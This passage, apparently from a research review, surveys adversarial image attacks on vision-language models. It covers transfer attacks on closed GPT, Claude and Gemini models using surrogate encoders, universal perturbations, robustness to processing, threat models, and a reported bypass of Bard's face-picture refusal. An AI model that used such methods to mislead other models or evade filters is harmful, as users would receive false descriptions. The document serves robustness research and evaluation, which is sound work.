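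The number of steps before an attack levels off also depends on how success is measured. In *Answer It or Not?* (2026), an untargeted attack levelled off after about 20 to 30 steps, because the reply only had to differ from the original. Schlarmann and Hein measured how well captions fitted the image, and that score was still falling after 1,000 steps. The plateau in the newer study shows that more steps would have changed few additional replies, but the answers might still have become less accurate.

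An attack's success rate also depends on its starting point. Carlini and colleagues advise trying at least one random starting point near the original image and mention ten as an effective number. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) replaced only the starting point of an existing attack, MAttackV2, and its average success rate on six recent open models, including Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, rose from 50.5% to 65.8%. The success rate of a stronger attack, PRAFAttack, rose from 61.6% to 69.0%. PRAFAttack's lead over MAttackV2 therefore shrank from 11 points to three, so most of the apparent difference between the two methods came from their starting points.

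Comparing an attack with random noise of the same strength shows how much of the damage comes from the optimisation, since some answers are so finely balanced that any change to the image can flip them. If noise at 8/255 lowers a model's accuracy by six points and the attack lowers it by eight, the optimisation accounts for only two of the eight points. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying at least 10,000 random alterations per image on a small number of images. If this random search finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed, the attack needs improvement.

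Defences also need to be tested against attacks designed with the defence in mind, because a defence can make gradients useless to a standard attack without making the model any more robust. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such an adapted attack to be of very limited use. One of Malik and colleagues' defences adds random noise to every image before the model processes it, so an attacker who optimises against a single noisy copy may fail on the next. To adapt the attack, they averaged the loss over several noisy copies at each step. The defence still helped considerably, but they report that the benefit does not extend to an attacker with full knowledge who adapts completely.

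They also warn that their list can expose a bad evaluation but doesn't guarantee that an evaluation is good. A useless defence could pass every test on it, and some of the strongest defences of the time had not met every item.

### What counts as a success

Even with identical outputs, the success rate depends on how researchers define it. The results of Fox and colleagues at 8/255 allow at least three versions:

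| Measure at 8/255 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of accuracy lost | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Originally correct answers lost, at least | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Answers wrong after the attack | 21.0% | 67.0% |

The last measure makes the attack on Llama look very successful, but the model already got 57.2% of the questions wrong on the unaltered images. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which compares 15 attacks on 16 defended image classifiers, avoids this problem by counting only inputs that the model first got right. The middle row uses that definition, but its figure is a minimum, because some wrong answers may have become right under attack and offset part of the loss. The paper also recommends plotting accuracy against budget instead of reporting accuracy at a few chosen budgets, which makes violations of the budget check easy to see.

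Many studies of vision-language models count a changed answer as a success, whether or not it is wrong. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, show how much such a choice can matter. They altered photographs by up to 16/255 to make four open models write a chosen phrase, such as a web address, and compared 6,615 pairs of replies to clean and altered images:

| Definition of success | Share of pairs |
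|---|---|
| A text comparison finds that the reply changed | 66.4% |
| A language model judges the change substantial or complete | 46.6% |
| The reply contains anything related to the chosen phrase | 0.756% |
| The reply contains the phrase word for word | 0.030% |

Depending on how success is defined, the same images succeed in about two thirds of cases or in two of 6,615. The upper half of the table is the relevant part for an untargeted attack, and even there the definition changes the success rate by 20 points. A caption can change without becoming wrong, for example from "a dog in a field" to "a dog in a grassy field". The judge's figure is not an error rate either, because the judge compares the two replies with each other and not with the truth. Liu and Lao found that the judge agreed reasonably well with a second language model, but this does not show that people would judge the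 replies the same way.

The average of 66.4% is also not close to the result for any individual model. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs, and its replies never changed, while at least 99% of the other models' replies did. If Liu and Lao had left out BLIP-2, the same attack would have averaged close to 100%.

The definition of success can change how attacks rank. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports how often each attack fooled UniDiffuser, a model that generates both images and text, and how often it produced the intended content. MF-it fooled the model slightly more often than AdvDiffVLM (91.1% versus 90.2%) but produced the intended content less often (48.2% versus 51.9%). M-Attack fooled the model 73.3% of the time and produced the intended content 23.1% of the time.

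Researchers can also define success by what happens inside the model. *Mind the Spike* (2026) studies massive activations, which are unusually large values in the internal features of vision-language models. Its attack tries to create or remove one of these activations, and it succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts on seven models, often with a budget of 1/255. But the same alterations lowered the models' scores by only a few points under official VQAv2 scoring and CIDEr.

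## Attacking models whose weights are secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini, so an attacker cannot compute the gradient that PGD follows. The attacker can instead compute an altered image on an open surrogate model and send it to the closed one. Szegedy and colleagues saw such images transfer between small networks in 2013. They probably transfer because networks trained on similar pictures rely on similar features, so an alteration that destroys those features in one network often damages them in another.

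### Why several surrogates work better than one

An image computed on a single surrogate often fails elsewhere because much of the alteration exploits peculiarities of that surrogate. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, treat a surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a direction that other models share and a direction specific to that surrogate. Write this as $g_i = c + s_i$, with $c$ for the shared part. If the attacker averages the gradients of $N$ surrogates whose specific parts are unrelated and equally long, $c$ stays the same and the rest shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. The cosine similarity between the average and the shared direction is then about

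$$\frac{\|c\|}{\sqrt{\|c\|^2 + \|s\|^2/N}}.$$

If the specific part is three times as long as the shared part, the similarity is 0.32 with one surrogate, 0.50 with three and 0.71 with nine. Real surrogates gain less from averaging because their specific parts partly overlap, especially if they are all versions of CLIP.

Attacks on closed models also succeeded more often with several surrogate encoders than with one. Dong and colleagues tested 20 photographs on Google's chatbot Bard. They fooled it on at most one photograph when they used a single encoder as the surrogate, on two or three with a pair of encoders, and on four with all three. Yuan and colleagues' attack, which is targeted, normally uses three CLIP encoders. With only one, its success rate fell from about 44% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 77% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 51% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash.

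Using a variety of surrogates also helps. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended an earlier attack, which used three CLIP encoders as surrogates, by adding the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. Success rates rose by 7.5 to 23 percentage points on all six open models tested. The largest gain was on InternVL3-78B and the smallest on InternVL3.5-14B. Both models are related to InternVL3-1B, so similarity to a surrogate can't fully explain the gains. The surrogates' training also matters. Mei and colleagues found that images made on encoders trained to resist attacks transfer better.

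Attackers can also filter the gradient. According to Yuan and colleagues, the part specific to one surrogate lies mostly in fine patterns that change from pixel to pixel. They split the gradient into patterns ranging from coarse to fine and multiply each by $(1-d)^{1.5}$, where $d$ is 0 for the coarsest and 1 for the finest. This raised average success on six models from 62.8% to 69.0%. An exponent of 3, which removes more of the fine patterns, lowered success to 53.5%, so some of that detail evidently transfers between models.

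### Bard and its rivals in 2023

In September and October 2023, Dong and colleagues tested whether untargeted adversarial images made with open models also fool commercial chatbots. They altered 100 photographs by up to 16/255 per pixel, using 500 steps to push the features of three open encoders away from their normal values. They counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot misidentified the main object. They ignored invented details and errors in colour, number or background.

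| Chatbot | Main object wrong, clean images | Main object wrong, altered images | Altered images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| ERNIE Bot | 4% | 86% | 0% |

Bard described a stone castle as two men, GPT-4V described a group of antelopes as hands, and ERNIE Bot described a cup of coffee as a watch. The photographs that fooled Bard still fooled it when the researchers reworded the request for a description.

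Because the rule is strict, these rates underestimate how often the answers contained some error. Refusals also make the chatbots harder to compare. Bing Chat refused to describe 30 of the 100 altered photographs because it detected noise in them, and it misidentified 26 of the other 70, or 37%. GPT-4V refused none. Dong and colleagues think its misidentification rate was higher partly because it gave vague descriptions where Bing Chat refused. A false description, such as two men where there is a castle, is worse for a user than the inconvenience of a refusal because it looks like a normal answer.

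Dong and colleagues also tried an attack on the text output, which succeeded against Bard on only 10% of the photographs, compared with 22% for the attack on image features. They suggest that vision encoders resemble one another but language models differ greatly, particularly since a commercial chatbot probably has a much larger language model than any of the surrogates. Damaged features can mislead any language model that receives them, but an attack on the text output adjusts the pixels to how a particular language model turns features into words, and Bard's may do this differently.

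The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. Because an image has several correct descriptions, the text attack aimed at a chosen sentence. This was a harder task than the feature attack's, although the same rule determined success for both. The text attack also used different surrogates (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4).

At the time, Bard refused pictures of people, and Dong and colleagues tried to get past this filter by attacking three open face detectors. At 16/255, Bard described 4 of 100 portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 8 of 100 portraits of 250 by 250 pixels. At 32/255, it described 7 of the larger portraits and 38 of the smaller ones. They conclude that larger pictures are harder to attack, though the portraits came from two collections that may differ in other ways.

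### Targeted tests on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models

Recent studies of closed models mostly run targeted attacks. The attacker picks a second, unrelated photograph and alters the first until the surrogates compute similar features for both. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, did this for 1,000 pairs of photographs, with five surrogates, 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. The closed model then described both the altered photograph and the target photograph in up to 25 words, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. These are their results for seven of the eleven closed models, next to those of an earlier attack, M-Attack-v2:

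| Model | M-Attack-v2 | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

Across all eleven models, the newer attack succeeded on 55.7% to 82.2% of the pairs. It matches both the class tokens of the two photographs and groups of similar patch tokens. At every step it tries the altered image at several brightness levels and colour balances, so the result depends less on how one surrogate handles light and colour. Without these variations, average success on a sample of 100 pairs fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

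The measurements seem reproducible. Three studies ran M-Attack-v2 against GPT-5.4 and got success rates of 36.9%, 37.9% and 38.3%, despite some differences in surrogates and prompts. The higher rates of newer attacks are therefore mostly due to the attacks themselves. Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. PRAF-Attack, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, succeeded less often on GPT-5.4 than on the older GPT-4o (60.8% versus 92.5%), but more often on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6 (76.5% versus 69.2%).

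Longer reasoning hardly protected the models. When Yuan and colleagues turned on the models' reasoning modes, the attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. They infer that the attack damages what the model perceives, and that further reasoning cannot repair this damage.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports still higher rates on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack covers parts of a photograph to see how a model's description changes, then concentrates the alteration on the parts that affect the description most. It succeeded in up to 93% of cases when an open model was used to find those parts, without querying the closed model, and in up to 97% when the closed model itself was queried. Both figures are the best results among several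 models, not averages.

These attacks need a much larger budget than attacks on a model whose weights are known. Yuan and colleagues averaged the success of their attack over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash:

| Budget | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

The targeted attack almost always failed when pixel changes were limited to 4/255, which Schlarmann and Hein call hardly visible. An attacker who knows the weights or the encoder can ruin most captions with changes that small. Only an untargeted test on models with secret weights would show how much of the difference comes from the secrecy and how much from the harder goal of forcing a specific output.

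### When a targeted success is also an untargeted one

A targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one when the model's description fits the target photograph and is false of the original. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a castle, using a photograph of a fire hydrant as the target, and the model might then describe only a hydrant. The attack would not count as an untargeted success if both photographs showed the same thing, or if the model mentioned the castle as well as the hydrant.

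The usual scoring does not detect the second case. GPT-4o receives descriptions of the altered and target photographs, but not of the original. Under the instructions that Wang, Ma and colleagues print, it should also give a high score when one description contains extra information that does not contradict the other. "A fire hydrant in front of a stone castle" could therefore score highly against "a red fire hydrant". That description falsely adds a hydrant but still mentions the castle, so the attack might well have failed under Dong and colleagues' rule.

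Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's definition suits this question better because it requires the answer to describe the target rather than the original. For the other studies, researchers could settle the matter with a second comparison, in which the judge sees the original photograph's description and decides whether the new one is false of that photograph. If they kept the models' answers, they would not need to repeat the attacks.

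That comparison would also find untargeted successes that the current scoring misses. If the model describes a sailing boat instead of a castle or a hydrant, the attack has failed as a targeted attack but succeeded as an untargeted one. The published rates could therefore underestimate or overestimate untargeted success.

The rates also depend heavily on how similar the two descriptions must be. Yuan and colleagues report their attack at four thresholds:

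| Required similarity | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

Under the judge's instructions, a score from 0.5 to 0.7 means that the descriptions share the same subject but differ in perspective or lack details, and a score from 0.3 to 0.5 means that they are related but not highly similar. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered PRAF-Attack's success rate with GPT-5.4 from 60.8% of pairs to 40.8%.

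A low threshold can make an ineffective attack look successful. Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks that hardly ever worked on the closed models. On the open model Gemma 3 27B, however, these attacks counted as successful on 54% to 68% of pairs at a threshold of 0.3, compared with 77.3% for Yuan and colleagues' own attack. Gemma's descriptions of unrelated photographs may resemble one another enough to pass that threshold. Scoring its descriptions of unaltered photographs against the targets would show how often this happens by chance.

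One of those four older attacks was the optimisation method that Dong and colleagues had used on Bard. It never succeeded on any of six closed models at a threshold of 0.5. Yuan and colleagues measured only whether the method produced the content of a chosen photograph, so their result does not show that the untargeted attack by Dong and colleagues would now fail.

These studies report only targeted results for GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and three versions of 5.6, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5, and for several Gemini models up to 3.7 Flash, so they leave the untargeted rate for these models unknown. An attacker who wants any wrong answer could use a targeted attack, so the untargeted risk is at least as high as the share of targeted images that make the model's answer false. At 16/255 that share is probably large, but the similarity scores are not enough to determine it.

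### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new alteration for every photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to any photograph, so the costly optimisation happens only once. To find it, the attacker looks for the pattern that does the most damage on average over many photographs $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and surrogate encoders $f_1, \dots, f_m$:

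$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(f_j(v_i+\delta),\, f_j(v_i)\big).$$

The pattern cannot exploit the details of any one photograph, so it should do less damage than a tailored alteration with the same budget.

In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce such patterns on request. The model converts an instruction, such as to make a vision-language model fail to recognise an image, into a vector. A second network converts the vector and some random numbers into a pattern. Neither network takes the image as input, so the attacker can add the same pattern to any image. For untargeted attacks, they trained the system on 16 versions of CLIP, an approach they took from X-Transfer, an earlier method for universal perturbations.

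They report untargeted success rates for captioning of 19.3% on COCO and 19.0% on Flickr30k at a budget of 12/255. X-Transfer reached 21.0% and 18.5%. These figures are shares of the CIDEr score lost, not shares of photographs with a wrong caption, and they come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model. Mei and colleagues measured a clean COCO score of 115.5 for that model, so a loss of 19.3% would leave about 93. The average doesn't show whether a fifth of the captions became worthless and the rest stayed intact, or whether most captions lost a few correct words.

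VEAttack, which tailors each alteration to its image and has access to the model's own encoder, reduced the same model's score to 7.1 with a third of the budget. The universal pattern is therefore a weak way to spoil captions, even on a model that uses CLIP. It had a much larger effect on CLIP itself, removing 64.7% of four CLIP encoders' accuracy at matching ImageNet photographs to labels. The effects probably differ because the pattern's training compares whole-image vectors rather than the patch tokens that LLaVA's language model receives.

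Sun and colleagues tested closed models, but only with targeted attacks and a similarity threshold of 0.3. The larger version of their system succeeded on 58.6% to 67.7% of about 100 images across five GPT and Gemini models. The average similarity was only 0.23 to 0.28, so many of the successes must have been loose matches.

*LAMP* deals with prompts that contain several images. The attacker might place altered advertisements on a web page, for example, without knowing how many other pictures a model will read there or in what order. *LAMP* learns a fixed number of universal perturbations on an open model and applies them to only some of the images in a prompt. One of its losses minimises

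$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct token at position $i$. A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 2.3 to the sum, but one with 0.01 contributes only 0.01. The optimisation therefore concentrates on correct tokens that are still likely, whereas the ordinary untargeted loss keeps rewarding the attacker for making an already improbable token more improbable.

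Another loss makes the tokens of text and unaltered images attend more to the altered images, so that two altered images can disturb how the model processes the other three. *LAMP* also weakens the link between an altered image and its label in the prompt, such as "image 2", because a perturbation that relies on that link may work in only one position.

### What compression, cropping, resizing and cameras do

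An altered image rarely reaches a model exactly as the attacker made it. Websites compress pictures, users crop them, and the operator's software resizes them. Jia and colleagues processed the altered images in several ways before sending them to six closed models, with 100 pairs per model. The figures are average targeted success rates:

| Processing | M-Attack-v2 | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
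| None | 63.8% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 55.7% | 80.3% |
| 16 brightness levels per colour | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 34.3% | 60.5% |

Reducing each colour from 256 levels to 16 puts the new levels 17/255 apart, so a change of 16/255 moves nearly every value to a neighbouring level and survives. A change of 1/255 disappears for most starting values and grows to a full level for the rest. The median filter weakens the attack more because it replaces each value with the middle one of the nine around it, which removes isolated changes.

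Yuan and colleagues obtained similar results for compression and also tested blurring and cropping. They used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of half a pixel. For cropping, they kept the central part of the image, at a ratio of 0.9, and enlarged it to the original 224 by 224 pixels.

| Processing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
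| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 48% | 80% | 55% |
| Slight blur | 3% | 29% | 22% |
| Crop and enlarge | 59% | 83% | 63% |

With 100 pairs per model, differences of a few points mean little. Cropping clearly did not protect the models, probably because the attack crops the image at random during optimisation and so favours alterations that work in many positions. The slight blur weakened the attack far more. If neighbouring pixels change by 16/255 in opposite directions, in a chessboard pattern, this blur reduces the change to about 5/255, but it leaves a change that is the same over a wide area unaltered.

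Compression weakens some attacks more than others. On four open models, it lowered the average success rate of PRAF-Attack from 88.6% to 70.1% and that of the older M-Attack from 60.7% to 40.8%. PRAF-Attack still succeeded on 81.2% of pairs against LLaVA-1.6-13B, but its success rate against Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 86.0% to 58.5%.

Shrinking an image should weaken fine patterns much as blurring does. If software halves the width and height by averaging, every four pixels become one. Four changes of 16/255 with unrelated signs typically average to about 8/255, and at that budget Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded less than half as often as at 16/255. However, these studies of recent closed models start with images of only 224 by 224 pixels, which a service has little reason to shrink. The closest they come to testing resizing is enlarging images after cropping, so their success rates may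 be too high for attacks on full-size photographs.

None of these tests used a camera. They all worked directly on the image file, and Sun and colleagues varied its contrast and brightness. Photographing a printed picture or a screen changes the angle, light and colours, and adds blur and noise at the same time. A blur of half a pixel stopped most of the attacks that had worked, so a slightly out-of-focus camera would probably stop many more, unless the attacker allowed for blur when computing the image.

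## Who gains from an arbitrary wrong answer

An untargeted attack is useful only to someone who benefits from an error no matter which error it is. This is usually true of people who want to avoid recognition. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. Software compares the stream with the copyrighted original, and the pirate succeeds if the software reports anything but a match. The same goes for a spammer trying to get an advertisement past a filter, and for someone who posts compromising pictures of another person on a network that screens for them.

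Saboteurs and competitors may also welcome any error, since enough errors will make users distrust a service. The content of the error matters more if the aim is to cause a scandal. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, recall the public outcry when Google's image classifier labelled two African Americans as "gorillas". Mistaking horses for a giraffe would hardly cause such an outcry. An attacker who wants to discredit a service with a single image therefore needs a particular kind of wrong answer, while an untargeted attacker needs many errors or a setting where any mistake is dangerous.

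Fraud and false messages normally require the attacker to control what the model outputs. Schlarmann and Hein discuss captions that guide users to a malicious website, which work only if the model writes the right address. Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who plays a disguised command to a voice assistant. That attacker needs the device to take a specific action, such as unlocking a door or buying something.

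Some goals fall between targeted and untargeted attacks because many outputs lead to the same decision. Suppose a camera system compares faces with those of 10,000 known people. Someone on a list of banned visitors gets in if the system mistakes them for almost anyone else. But if the door opens only for 20 authorised people, and each wrong identity is equally likely, an arbitrary error opens it 0.2% of the time. If a filter has only two outputs, "allowed" and "prohibited", there is only one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

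### Integrity or availability

Security researchers who classified attacks on machine learning before vision-language models existed used "targeted" in a different sense. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes targeted attacks, which concern one input or a few, from indiscriminate ones, which concern a broad class of inputs. The distinction depends on which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong, regardless of what it outputs instead. An attacker who alters one particular photograph of horses to get any wrong answer runs an untargeted attack in today's terms but a targeted one in the paper's. A universal perturbation meant to make the model misread every photograph would be indiscriminate.

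*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) avoids the confusion by using separate terms for the output. Evasion, an attack that alters the input of a trained model, is error-specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong class and error-generic if any wrong class will do. An untargeted adversarial image is therefore error-generic evasion.

NIST's current taxonomy, published in March 2025, also recognises untargeted evasion and counts evasion as an integrity violation. It defines an integrity violation as interference that makes a system perform badly at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker. This covers untargeted attacks, because any wrong output suits the attacker. Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, says in a presentation that integrity violations "cause incorrect model output".

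An attack on availability keeps other people from getting timely and reliable access to a system, for example by making a model write almost endless answers. But a service that promptly returns nonsense may be as useless as one that doesn't respond, and NIST's categories partly reflect this. NIST classifies poisoning training data as an attack on availability if it degrades a model on all inputs, and does the same for injecting instructions that stop a model from giving helpful answers. However, it classifies arbitrarily incorrect summaries as a breach of integrity.

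Wrong answers about a few altered photographs are therefore a breach of integrity. They become a breach of availability when they are so common that people can no longer use the service, a distinction Barreno and colleagues also make. To cause that many errors, an attacker would have to alter a large share of the images the service receives.

The closest match to untargeted adversarial images in NIST's taxonomy is evasion, which appears in the part on predictive models such as classifiers. The part on generative models has no obvious place for these images. Its main categories for attacks on a finished model are direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, and an altered photograph without instructions fits neither.

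### The case against taking the threat seriously

Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers try to fool machine learning systems. Their objection is to the usual rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only imperceptibly. They sorted attacks by what the attacker may submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
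|---|---|
| A given image with undetectable changes | None found |
| A given image with any change that preserves its content | Pirated boxing match |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything with a certain content or function | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Well over fifty papers on defences had assumed rules closest to the first row. The pirate's viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes invisible. Drivers who want to avoid a speeding ticket gain nothing from a subtly altered licence plate, because a misreading may lead a person to check the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph also stops that person from reading it.

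In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model makes a mistake. They also showed that robustness to small changes can offer little protection against large ones. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits had withstood small alterations, but it failed completely when the attacker could change the background freely while leaving the digit readable. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, after a median of six attempts.

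These objections apply especially to untargeted attacks. Blurring a photograph, covering part of it or swapping it for another can easily cause some error, but is unlikely to make a model write a chosen sentence. Such crude methods therefore compete better with a computed alteration when the attacker needs a less specific output.

Evidence about actual attackers points the same way. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics. They found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. They also examined web pages that had made a commercial phishing detector uncertain. Their slides list about 9,000 such pages for July 2022, while NIST's account of the case gives 4,600. Most of the pages were unlike the detector's training data. Among 100 evasive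 pages, the researchers found cropped, masked and blurred images but no sign of optimisation.

NIST describes similar methods in identity fraud. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' point for systems that detect network intrusions. It considers blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, the most practical attack on these systems.

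The phishing study could have missed some attacks, though, because it covered only pages that the detector was unsure about, and a well-optimised page might have made the detector confidently wrong. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed, and an arbitrary wrong answer looks much like an ordinary mistake. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

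They also think researchers do a poor job of measuring the resources an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winners needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, but the third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners last. Counting queries misses the winners' extra human effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted labour.

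Raff and colleagues turn the argument about cost into a rule for companies. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy a company gives up by using a robust model. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on others. If an ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attacker costs $c_a$, their equation implies that the robust model reduces the cost of errors only if

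$$z < \frac{c_a\,pA}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}.$$

When all errors cost the same, this reduces to $z < pA$. With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile, even before counting the cost of training it. If an attacker's error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the robust model can be almost 48 percentage points less accurate and still be worthwhile. Raff and colleagues give the example of a wrongly approved loan whose borrower moves the money out of legal reach. Untargeted attacks usually fit the equal-cost assumption better than fraud does, because the wrong answers resemble the model's own mistakes. The exception is when an attacker can choose a moment when any mistake is costly.

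### Replies to the sceptics

An invisible alteration is useful mainly when a person also sees the image, because a blurred or covered photograph would warn them and a swapped one would show them something else. Gilmer and colleagues concede that subtle changes give an attacker better deniability and may let the attack go undetected for longer. But they don't consider invisibility a strict requirement, since an attacker who can't achieve it may still succeed with a more visible change. An untargeted attack gains more deniability than a targeted one, because people are less likely to investigate when a model miscounts the people in a photograph than when it suddenly prints a stranger's web address.

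Attacking vision-language models also takes less effort than attacking many of the security systems that the sceptics discuss. An attacker can't normally download a company's intrusion detector, and changes to network traffic must leave the traffic working. With a vision-language model, the attacker can compute gradients using a public vision encoder and set pixels to almost any value, and untargeted attacks do much of their damage in a few steps. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds that such an attack uses the system as intended, which makes it much safer for the attacker than breaking into the computer that runs it.

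An attacker without gradients can still optimise. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This takes more queries than using gradients, and a service may notice them. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first layers of Facebook's spam filter are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on repeated queries.

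Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the sceptical paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees with part of it. He thinks security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. If a model misreads 5% of photographs, an attacker who needs it to misread a particular one has a 5% chance of success. A computed alteration can cause the error on demand, and the same file may then fool every product that uses the same encoder. According to Schneier on Security, attacks of this type should also scale better than hacking computers one at a time. Universal perturbations would let an attacker reuse one alteration on any photograph, but those that Sun and colleagues tested did little damage to captions.

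Untargeted attacks are also useful for testing, whether or not anybody wants to carry them out. NIST gives testing against a worst-case adversary as the main reason to study white-box attacks. If no alteration within a budget can make an answer wrong, none can turn it into a chosen wrong answer either, so a guarantee against untargeted attacks also covers fraud and false messages. The guarantee holds only within that budget, and Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with the backgrounds of digits shows how little protection it may give against larger changes.

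### Altering a photograph to protect it

Sometimes the owner of a photograph alters it because they want friends to see everything in it but don't want a model to extract private details. Blurring would hide those details from the friends too. An ordinary untargeted attack would leave the photograph looking normal but also spoil the model's description of everything else in it. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) therefore try to hide only a selected region from the model.

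Their method works on attention inside the vision encoder. In each layer, an attention head updates the token $i$ with a weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij}V_j$, where $V_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to it. A private region $R$ can influence other tokens only through the terms with $j$ in $R$. The attack makes those terms small by reducing both factors:

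$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in R} A^{(l,h)}_{ij} \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\in R}\big\|V^{(l,h)}_j\big\|_2\Big).$$

The outer sums run over the first $L$ layers and all $H$ attention heads, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. If attention to a private patch falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and the patch's vector shrinks by half, the patch contributes a twentieth of what it did.

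The choice of layers matters because tokens gradually lose their link to a place in the image. In BLIP-2's encoder, tokens attend mostly to themselves and their neighbours until about layer 24, and then mix information from the whole picture. When the attack covered the first 24 layers, 6.1% of the objects it was meant to hide were still detectable, compared with 65.4% when it covered 32 layers. For LLaVA-1.5, attacking one layer was enough to hide the objects.

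Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a box around an object that the model could originally detect. They asked whether the object was in the image, then compared captions of the original and altered photographs, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. For comparison, they adapted Hu and colleagues' attack on encoder features so that it targeted only the patches in the box:

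| Model | Objects still detected, adapted attack | Objects still detected, VIP | Caption similarity, adapted attack | Caption similarity, VIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.1% | 1.7% | 0.375 | 0.510 |
| InstructBLIP | 34.1% | 10.5% | 0.147 | 0.302 |
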